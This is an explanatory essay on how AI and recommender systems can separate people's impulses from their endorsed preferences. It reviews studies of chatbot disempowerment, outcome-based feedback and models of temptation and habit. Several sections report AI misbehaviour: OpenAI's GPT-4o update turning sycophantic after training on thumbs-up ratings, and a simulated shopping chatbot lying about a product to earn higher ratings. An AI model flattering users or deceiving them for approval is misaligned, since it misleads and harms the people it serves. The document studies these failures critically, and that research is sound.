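Better decoding would not close the gap between impulses and endorsed preferences, as compulsions show. Suppose the new parent were paralysed and used such a device to ask their partner, for the twentieth time that day, "You don't think I'd hurt the baby, do you?" The question would be deliberate, and the device should say it for them. But a system that also learned their preferences from what they said would count twenty deliberate requests for reassurance, although the parent wants to stop needing to ask.

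## Asking people what they endorse

If a chatbot reassures the new parent that they won't hurt the baby, the parent may give the answer a thumbs-up. The rating is sincere, but it records relief that may wear off within the hour.

People who rate an answer straight away are still in the mood they were in when they asked for it, and they don't yet know its consequences. A thumbs-up is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the answer was correct, kind, or what the person hoped to hear.

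### High ratings for advice that people may regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

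A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. A chatbot that confirms a delusion could distort someone's beliefs. A user who asks it to judge whether their partner is a bad person delegates a value judgment, and one who sends a breakup message it wrote, word for word, delegates an action.

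Language models rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs. The figure was 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

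Sharma and colleagues then ran the same analysis on 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe potential in all three categories (beliefs, value judgments and actions). The paper charts the gaps but doesn't state their size.

People who click a rating button may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier is also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but an error of one level is enough for a mild case to be rated moderate and therefore flagged.

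People may also endorse handing over a decision. In one invented conversation from the study, a tired user with a report due at five still hasn't eaten at one in the afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". A preference model, or reward model, gave 0.84 to a reply that told the user what to do and −0.14 to one that offered much the same advice but handed the decision back. The researchers classed the higher-scoring reply as disempowering, but many people would be glad the next day that the chatbot had told them to eat lunch.

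The cases of regret are more troubling. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many later said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". About 1 in 5,600 of the December conversations (0.018%) contained signs that someone had acted against their values in this way.

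Among the rated interactions, those with such signs scored well below the baseline. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected and don't show that ratings become more accurate once people see the results. Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave above-average ratings. Most expressed no regret, presumably because they had not discovered the mistake.

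Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. Their analysis would have missed someone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude, so they consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound. They suggest interviewing users, following them across conversations, and having chatbots check in with them periodically.

### What happened when OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings

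In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

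OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction, finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The user test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on all of these. Developers who train a model on immediate ratings need a different kind of evidence to check it.

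OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode does not show how much of the damage came from the ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

### Asking once the outcome is known

One remedy is to ask people only after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction.

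In their scoring, a shopper gets 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails to meet their requirement. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A chatbot falsely says that one model qualifies, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true. If it would be the cheapest suitable set, the shopper expects a score of

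0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

If the chatbot were honest, the shopper would have nothing to buy and the score would be 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the lie, but once the television arrives, the lie scores −1 and honesty still scores 0.

Liang and colleagues trained one version of a small language model on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model played the shopper, produced the outcomes and gave the feedback. The researchers then recruited 200 people and had half use each version. Participants received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

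| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome were no useful sign of which chatbot was better, but ratings given afterwards differed by more than a point. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

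This is strong evidence that early ratings can hide bad advice, but the shoppers were misinformed rather than tempted. The researchers gave them a fixed requirement, and they only needed to find out whether the product met it. The late-night viewer already knows that watching the clips means losing sleep. Simulating the outcome would not help much, because a language model playing the viewer the next morning would produce whatever regret its training made likely.

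Outcomes also depend on luck. A viewer may not mind having stayed up if a morning meeting is cancelled, or may blame the clips for tiredness caused by a neighbour's crying baby. Morning answers are also biased against the clips, because the pleasure is over and the viewer has to get up, just as midnight answers are biased in their favour. Asking later in the day about several evenings should reduce both problems.

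### What people click on and what they say they want

Another approach changes what people are asked rather than when they are asked. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles and asked about each one, "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

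The researchers used the answers to train two sets of models, one for each question. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the posts, and the models predicted which of the remaining ten articles each person would most want to read. Some participants received the "actual" recommendation, some the "ideal" one and some a random article. They could accept the recommendation or opt for an article drawn at random from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article whatever they chose, so the reactions did not come only from people who had found it appealing.

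The two recommendations differed for 2,504 people. The "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Among these people, 52% of those offered the "actual" article accepted it, compared with 40% of those offered the "ideal" one.

| Average answer, from 1 to 7 | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
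|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the "actual" article more but thought more highly of the "ideal" one. Both scored higher than the random article on every measure, so the two kinds of preference overlap considerably.

In the table, the gains from the "ideal" models fall from 0.71 for feeling better off to 0.39 for time well spent and 0.18 for using the service again. This is possibly because "better off" appeals to the same standard as "ideally", so people who had been given something improving said that it had improved them. Even with the "ideal" models, the average rating for feeling better off was just below the middle of the scale. People also gave all these answers within minutes of reading, and those who said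 they would use the service again may not do so.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared users' stated preferences with the ranking on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

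Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it picked were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. So what people engaged with differed from what they said they wanted mainly in politics. A platform that looked only at the overall average would have concluded that its users were content.

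Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would look like. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of roughly twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer that were hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

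This differs from what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where the feed favoured people's own racial or religious group but their ratings hardly did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may deliberately prefer their own political side. If so, asking people what they want removes the biases they would disown and keeps the ones they endorse, as a measure of endorsement should. Whether a platform should show people insults about the other party because they want them is a separate decision.

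As a compromise, the researchers used hostility only to break ties, placing tweets hostile to the other side last among those a person had rated equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. All of these results are simulated, since nobody used either feed. A pool of twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, may also have contained few civil posts from opponents.

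### Standing requests in plain language

Surveys ask about items one at a time. A person could instead tell the system once what they want, for instance "no political content after 8 p.m.". Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a recommender that accepts such requests. It adds a term to the usual score for each item:

new score = usual score + w × match with the request

The usual score predicts mostly engagement, and w determines how much the request counts. To train the system, Carroll and colleagues generated 220,000 examples by having language models invent requests from film fans and judge how well particular films would satisfy those requests. A faster model learned to imitate these judgments, so a new request could change the recommendations immediately.

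Suppose the late-night viewer writes, "After midnight, put my lesson first." From their past choices, the clips score 1.39 higher than the lesson. If the lesson matches the request at 0.9 and the clips at 0.1, the lesson gains 0.8 × w on the clips. With w = 1 the clips still come first, and with w = 2 the lesson does. (In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined rankings instead of raw scores, because that worked better.)

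Platforms usually choose weights like w by testing them on users. A platform that kept whichever value produced the most viewing would probably end up ignoring requests like this one. Carroll and colleagues note that the user could set the weight instead.

In a study with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, the system gave people a greater sense of control and more satisfaction with their recommendations, without reducing engagement. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and few people regret their taste in films, so the results may not carry over to choices that people regret more often.

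A standing request is useful evidence of endorsement because the person can write it at a calm moment and say when it applies, and nobody has to guess what they meant by "ideally." But it can go out of date. A viewer who asks for lessons before an exam may not want them after it, so the system should ask people to renew their requests, as it should with blocks.

When users don't ask for a change, that is very weak evidence that they endorse what they are shown. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use the controls recommenders already offer, such as "see less often" buttons.

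A request, like a block, may come from fear. If the new parent writes, "Never show me anything about babies being hurt," the app should comply without inferring that the subject tempts them.

### How self-reports go wrong

The wording of a question can change the answer. Khambatta and colleagues' two questions differ by little more than a word, yet they led to different articles for thousands of people. People also seem to report fewer temptations when a question uses that word. A builder can check for this by giving a random share of users a differently worded version. If "Was this a good use of your evening?" and "Are you glad you watched this?" produce opposite answers, the preference is unsettled. Questions about a particular evening also leave less room for interpretation than "Do you like short clips?"

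People may also answer in a way that makes them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. This may be why some people say they would ideally read about personal finance and then pick the paternity scandal. However, some evidence suggests that this is not always the main motive. If Milli and colleagues' participants had mainly wanted to seem fair-minded, they would have rejected insults aimed at the other side, and they largely did not. Keeping answers private, so that no person reads them individually, probably reduces the bias.

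People answer carelessly when they are tired. Milli and colleagues asked several questions about each of about twenty tweets, and although they excluded people who failed attention checks, they could not rule out fatigue. An app has to ask users much less if it is to keep getting careful answers for years.

Shame is harder to deal with because people hide what they are ashamed of, as some parents do with thoughts of harming their baby. An app cannot easily make honest answers as safe as the researchers in British Columbia did. It may share data with advertisers or hand it to a court, so a parent who fears losing their child has good reason to deny having such thoughts.

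Randomised response, a long-established survey technique, can help when researchers only need to know how common something is. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a single "yes" reveals little about the person who gave it. If 44% of parents have had such thoughts, about 72% will say "yes", and the researcher can work backwards to the 44%.

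That also makes the method unsuitable for learning one person's preferences. But a preference-learning system seldom needs information about an intrusive thought, as long as it avoids learning from the traces the thought leaves. The parent could help with this, without explaining anything, by pressing a button marked "Don't learn from the last ten minutes", provided the app keeps no record of what the button covered.

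Finally, people can state ideals they do not really hold, like Arpaly's student who preaches selfishness. The viewer might say every January that they would rather study, because serious people study, yet be no happier on the evenings they spend studying.

Khambatta and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this concern. Reactions did not detectably differ in pattern between people who had accepted the recommended article and those who had not. So even among people who would have passed it up, the "ideal" article scored higher on feeling better off and time well spent, which would be surprising if their ideals were just talk. But an article takes a few minutes and a course takes months, so the best test is to ask people after they have lived with the ideal for a while. If the viewer takes the lesson on ten evenings and is glad of it on only two, the app should offer an easy way to drop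 the plan.

Despite these failures, reports are still worth using alongside choices, because the two tend to go wrong in different ways. Someone may overstate their wish to study out of vanity, but vanity is unlikely to make them watch clips alone at one in the morning. When a report and a choice disagree, the builder at least knows which preference to examine, and a model can combine the two kinds of evidence.

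### A sample protocol

The following questions, for an app like the late-night viewer's, resemble those in the studies of everyday desire, but the app should ask about only one or two sessions a week. It should choose the sessions at random and include lessons and daytime viewing, so that being asked does not feel like a reproach.

The app asks once as the session ends and again one to seven days later, after reminding the person what they watched. It uses the same wording both times, because different wording could itself change the answer.

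| Question | Reason for asking at the time | Reason for asking again later |
|---|---|---|
| Did you want to watch this? | Memory of a pull fades quickly, and someone may have been watching out of habit | Shows whether any of the appeal has lasted |
| Did it conflict with something else you wanted to do? | Separates temptations from harmless desires | The person now knows what the session cost them |
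| Did you try to resist, or to avoid it in advance? | Reveals a struggle that a record of plays would miss | Gives people a chance to mention precautions, such as leaving the phone in another room |
| Should the app learn from this and show you more like it at similar times? | Records what the person wants the app to do while the pull is still there | Comes closest to asking directly whether they endorse the preference |

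Every question should allow "no view" and "I'd rather not say". The app should store "no view" as an answer but treat "I'd rather not say" as missing, because counting it as a "no" would penalize people for keeping something private.

People like to be consistent, so their first answer may influence their second. The app can check for this by skipping the first round of questions for a random share of people. If their later answers differ much from everyone else's later answers, the early questions are affecting the result.

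Suppose the viewer says at one in the morning that they wanted the clips, that watching them conflicted with little else, that they did not resist, and that the app should learn from the session. Two days later, they still say they wanted the clips, but they report a conflict with the course and do not want the app to learn from that night. The app should keep both sets of answers. Averaging them would hide the change, which suggests that the viewer had stopped thinking about the course while watching.

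The questions can also reveal a compulsion. If the parent spends an evening watching videos about whether people act on violent thoughts, they might say that they wanted to watch, tried to stop, and don't want the app to learn from it. The app would then have a reason not to recommend more such videos, without the parent having to tell it about the thought.

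## Estimating impulse and endorsed value as two quantities

An app that asks about only one or two sessions a week has to estimate the answers for the rest. An ordinary reward model would give each video a single score, mixing how strongly it draws in the late-night viewer with how much they value having watched it. Several research groups have built models that estimate the two separately. Since choices alone cannot separate them, each model adds an assumption about what reflects value, such as later visits or ratings.

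### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform run purely for its users' benefit can harm them if it treats what they consume as what they want. The paper uses the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest evidently likes chips, or move it away because the guest would rather stop.

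Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as a deliberate self, which decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self, which reacts to each item. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues straight to the next one; otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. They assume rather than show that only the deliberate self's preferences are the user's own.

The value, v, is what the deliberate self gains from an average item while it still wants to watch. The opportunity cost, W, is what the user would have gained by doing something else in that time, such as sleeping. After each item, the deliberate self wants to continue with probability q. The item triggers the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

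On average, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items that they want, and then p/(1 − p) more because the impulsive self keeps going. The extra items bring no value and still cost W each, so

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose a clip is worth 1.5 to the viewer, the same time asleep is worth 1, and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its mix of clips.

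| Mix of clips | Clips per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the viewer's considered interest for longer (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6 | 3.0 |
| Moreish (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.7) | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Even more moreish (p = 0.75) | 0, because the viewer stops opening the app | 0 |

Two of the mixes produce sessions of six clips, but one leaves the viewer better off and the other worse off. A platform that measured only session length could not tell the two apart. It would also see sessions grow steadily until the viewer quit "cold turkey". If the platform can change only the moreishness, sessions are longest at the point where the viewer gains nothing from them.

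Moreishness is not always bad, because the clips that are hardest to stop watching may also be more valuable. Suppose a clip's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 1.5 + p. The viewer then does best when p is about 0.55, with a net benefit of 4.0 from sessions of about six clips. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to about 0.87, where sessions last almost 12 clips and the viewer's net benefit is zero.

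Long sessions can also be bad for the user even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

For simplicity, the model assigns no value to clips the viewer watches after they meant to stop. Some of those clips might still be funny, so the model probably overstates how harmful some sessions are.

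### Measuring the unwanted part of a session

The platform can estimate moreishness if it collects data besides session length, most simply by asking people how much they wanted to watch. If a viewer wanted five clips and watched seven, the two extra clips give p/(1 − p) = 2, so p is about 0.67. But reducing unwanted viewing should not be the platform's only goal, since that goal would be fully met if nobody opened the app.

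Surveys after sessions of different lengths also help. A viewer may watch for a very long time because they stayed interested or because they couldn't stop, and the stronger of the two is the more likely cause. In the model, the expected benefit therefore eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p, and falls if p is greater than q. If satisfaction rises for the first half hour and then declines, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching.

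Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest identifying moreish content by changing a platform's design and observing how users respond. A reminder to take a break gives users a chance to decide deliberately whether to leave. If many people leave at that point, the content was probably moreish, although some may leave because the reminder annoyed them. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

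Offering more choices can make an impulsive choice more likely. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of triggering the impulsive self, a screen with five thumbnails has a 67% chance of doing so, and one with ten has an 89% chance. The deliberate self would have better options to choose from but would choose less often.

### Users who try to train the algorithm

People can also try to teach a platform their preferences by refusing content they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* examines when this is worth the effort for someone whose impulses determine how long they watch.

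Suppose the viewer gets a benefit of 10 from a lesson and 8 from a clip, but spends longer on clips, so the platform prefers to show them. Each time the viewer refuses a clip, they give up 8 now in the hope of getting lessons later. If other users' behaviour has already led the platform to favour clips, refusing pays only for someone who looks far enough ahead:

planning horizon > 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 recommendations

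Someone with a shorter horizon will watch the clips, and the platform will keep showing them. If a clip were worth only 2, the required horizon would fall to 1.25. Temptations are therefore hardest to train away when they are nearly as good as the alternative.

A "not interested" button makes this easier because the viewer can object to clips without refusing all of them. If clips hold the viewer twice as long as lessons and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. If pressing it took almost no effort, the horizon would fall to 3.

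These results are purely theoretical, and they assume that users know how much each kind of content benefits them. They also require users to plan several recommendations ahead to train the algorithm. A tired person late at night is unlikely to do that, so the people who most need to train the algorithm may be the least able to.

### Return visits as a sign of value

Kleinberg and colleagues' model treats opening the app as deliberate and staying on it as partly impulsive. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues go further in *System-2 Recommenders* (2024) by trying to infer value from when people come back. They argue that the pull of a tempting session fades quickly, while a useful session keeps bringing people back for longer.

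They use a point process, which is a model of when events happen. At every moment it gives a rate, such as two visits a day. In the kind they chose, a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. A user's rate of visits is

rate = μ + sum over past sessions of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the user's baseline rate of visits and s is the time since a past session. On average, that session triggers α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through lasting value. The β's determine how quickly these effects fade, and Agarwal and colleagues assume the impulsive effect fades faster.

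In their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Suppose time is measured in days, and an evening of clips has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, while a lesson has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after clips | Extra visits per day after a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits triggered | 0.5 | 0.5 |

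Both sessions trigger half a visit on average, so a platform that only counted visits would rate them equally. But the clips bring the viewer back within hours, and the lesson does so over days.

The system describes every item by a list of features. For each user, it learns which features tend to precede quick returns and which tend to precede later ones, then recommends items with the second kind. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data, this method recovers both sets of preferences, provided that the two effects fade at different speeds and the user sees sufficiently varied content. The proof also requires that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Most real recommenders don't meet this condition because they respond to behaviour.

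On artificial data, ranking by the method's estimate of value gave simulated users the highest possible benefit. Ranking by value and impulse together gave them about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. The method could not separate the effects of value and impulse when both faded at the same speed.

It also needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but people with the same visiting pattern may differ in whether they endorse it.

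### Habit also brings people back

The mathematics separates users' quick returns to a platform from their slow ones. Treating the slow returns as a sign of value is a further assumption, and the main reason to doubt it is that people may also return out of habit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, and accept that someone may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their long-term goals.

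Such behaviour seems to be common. In an experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) found that temporary payments for using social media less had lasting effects, which suggests that using it is a habit. People also used it substantially less when they could set limits on their future screen time. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a later brief for Brookings (2026), they conclude that habit makes these problems worse over time.

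If every session strengthened the viewer's habit equally, the habit might do little harm to the rankings, because it wouldn't raise the estimated value of one type of video over another. But if clips build the habit faster than lessons do, the model will attribute lasting value to clips. Similarly, it would wrongly rate search results as very useful because the new parent searches for reassurance every night.

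Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. This weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' model too, which assumes that users stop opening the app as soon as it makes them worse off on average. A user who underestimates how long they will stay may keep opening it.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because of its addictive design (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, including how often people open the app. Frequent visits could indicate either value or compulsion, depending on the person, so a platform would need to ask users which it is.

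A user's failure to return is also ambiguous. They might leave a language app because it was useless or because they had learned the language.

There is better evidence that return visits are some indication of quality on average. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from several large platforms. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality criteria for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active than other users after two years.

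Both results fit the idea that poor content loses its appeal over time. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that people return more often to feeds ranked by predicted engagement than to roughly chronological ones, so less engaging feeds do not consistently bring people back more often. The platforms measured users' activity but did not measure whether they were glad to have come back.

### Enrichment and temptation

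Ratings offer another way to separate the two quantities. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give every item an enrichment, u, its real value to a particular user, and a temptation, v, its immediate appeal. They do not say whether real value means what the person says they want, their long-term benefit or something else.

Both quantities affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but in different proportions. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings give more weight to enrichment than choices do, because rating something usually involves more reflection than picking it. Suppose the weights are

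choice score = 0.25u + 0.75v

rating score = 0.75u + 0.25v

and that the viewer can watch a documentary or a clip.

| | Enrichment (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |

The viewer picks the clip and rates the documentary higher. A system that knew both scores and both weights could work backwards. Three times the rating score is 2.25u + 0.75v, and subtracting the choice score leaves 2u, so

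u = (3 × rating score − choice score) / 2

This gives (19.5 − 3.5)/2 = 8 for the documentary and (11.25 − 7.25)/2 = 2 for the clip, which are the correct values.

Now suppose that the viewer rates videos less thoughtfully than the system assumes and gives u and v equal weight. The rating scores become 5 for the documentary and 5.5 for the clip. If the system still assumes a weight of 0.75 on enrichment, it infers

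documentary: (15 − 3.5)/2 = 5.75

clip: (16.5 − 7.25)/2 ≈ 4.63

The documentary's lead shrinks from 6 points to about 1. The system still ranks the two correctly, whereas the ratings alone would now favour the clip. But if enrichment had a weight of only 0.4 in the ratings, the system would infer 4.85 for the documentary and 5.68 for the clip, and rank them in the wrong order. It would make this mistake even though ratings would still weight enrichment more than choices do, as assumed.

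### What the assumption about ratings settles

Suppose the system is given the exact scores in the table and the weight of enrichment in choices, 0.25, but is told only that enrichment has a higher weight in ratings. Each of the following weights for ratings would then fit the data perfectly.

| Weight that ratings give to enrichment | Documentary's enrichment | Clip's enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.75 |
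| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | −3.25 |

The clip could be mildly worthwhile or harmful, and no number of further picks and ratings of these two videos would settle which. In every row, however, the documentary is more enriching. This follows from rewriting the formula as

u = rating score + k × (rating score − choice score)

where k depends on the two weights. If ratings weight enrichment more than choices do, k cannot be negative. An item with a higher rating score and a lower choice score than another must therefore have more enrichment, whatever the exact weights. When one item has the higher score on both, the order can depend on k.

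The assumption also lets us tell whether an item is more enriching than tempting, because its rating score minus its choice score has the same sign as u − v. The difference is positive for the documentary and negative for the clip.

Even these limited conclusions hold only if the viewer weighs things the same way for both items. Someone who rates documentaries generously to seem cultured but rates clips honestly would violate this assumption. The method counts as "enrichment" anything that affects ratings more than choices, so if ratings reflect vanity or shame, the estimates will too.

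The method is also sensitive to noise. With the example's weights, a 1-point error in a rating changes the estimated enrichment by 1.5 points. If ratings weighted the two quantities equally and the system knew it, the same error would change the estimate by 3 points, because ratings and choices would be more alike and the system would have to magnify the difference between them. Most people rate few of the things they watch, so a platform would usually have to predict the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues report that at one platform, predicted answers to questions about individual items typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

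In practice, a platform does not observe choice scores either, since each pick shows only that one option scored higher than the others. Anwar and colleagues therefore combine data from many users and describe every user and item with a few hidden features. Their program then searches for the features and weights that best reproduce all the picks and ratings. They do not prove that only one set of weights would fit.

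### Why recommending only enriching items can fail

One of the researchers once rented the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a system should aim to increase the enrichment people actually get, which depends on what they would do if they didn't follow the recommendation.

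For a single recommendation, the expected enrichment is

chance of picking it × its enrichment + chance of not picking it × enrichment of the alternative

Suppose the choice score of the viewer's alternative varies from night to night, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Besides the documentary and the clip, the app has a popular science video whose enrichment and temptation are both 6.

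| Recommendation | Chance of picking it | Expected enrichment if the alternative is another feed (u = 1) | Expected enrichment if the alternative is sleep (u = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 7% | 1.5 | 8.9 |
| Popular science video | 84% | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Clip | 99% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The documentary is the most enriching item, but it is the worst recommendation if the viewer would otherwise scroll through another feed. The viewer nearly always ignores the documentary and gets almost nothing from scrolling. The science video is less enriching but appealing enough to watch.

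If the viewer would otherwise sleep, the documentary is the best of the three because they will probably ignore it and go to bed. Recommending nothing would be slightly better. A company that earns money from viewing has little reason to do either, and it would first have to find out what the viewer does after closing the app. Anwar and colleagues suggest using short surveys to find this out.

Adding a tempting item can do harm even when better ones are available. If the app showed the science video and the clip together, the viewer would pick the clip. In a model without temptation, an extra option cannot make anyone worse off, since they can always ignore it.

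Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the item with the highest expected enrichment each time is also the best strategy over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. But their model does not include habit. If each science video made the viewer more likely to reach for the phone the next night, choosing the best item each evening might not be the best strategy over a month.

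They suggest that a platform could let users choose between the proposed system and one based on engagement, and expect that users would always choose the proposed system because the deliberate self would be deciding. But some people may want to keep a tempting feed available even when they are thinking clearly, as some of the grocery shoppers studied by Sadoff and colleagues may have wanted with tempting food.

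### Tests with simulated choices

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. On average, the simulated users gave enrichment a weight of about 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices. They made random recommendations for 25 rounds to collect initial data, then measured how much enrichment each user got over the next 50 rounds. They compared their method with recommendations based on enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks.

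Their method did best in every reported scenario, including those in which it had to estimate enrichment and temptation from picks and ratings. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, recommending by clicks or temptation beat recommending by ratings or enrichment, because it kept people away from the less enriching alternatives. This supports the argument about *Lawrence of Arabia*. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows only that the method can work if real people behave that way too.

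The other test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. The data did not include which films people had been recommended or had turned down, so the researchers simulated this from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, which made a film's enrichment equal to its rating. They then estimated each film's temptation, treated the estimates as the true values, and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their method again did better than recommending by ratings or clicks.

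This evidence is weaker than the real ratings may suggest, because the researchers used their own model both to make the recommendations and to calculate how much people gained from them. Someone may also rate a film years after seeing it, so the date of a rating is a poor guide to when they chose the film. Neither test checked the estimates of enrichment or temptation against people's own judgement of what they had watched.

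The method would also need changes for short clips. Anwar and colleagues say it is better suited to services like Netflix and YouTube, where people choose what to watch, than to social media feeds, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model fits a feed more closely, but they did not test it on user data.

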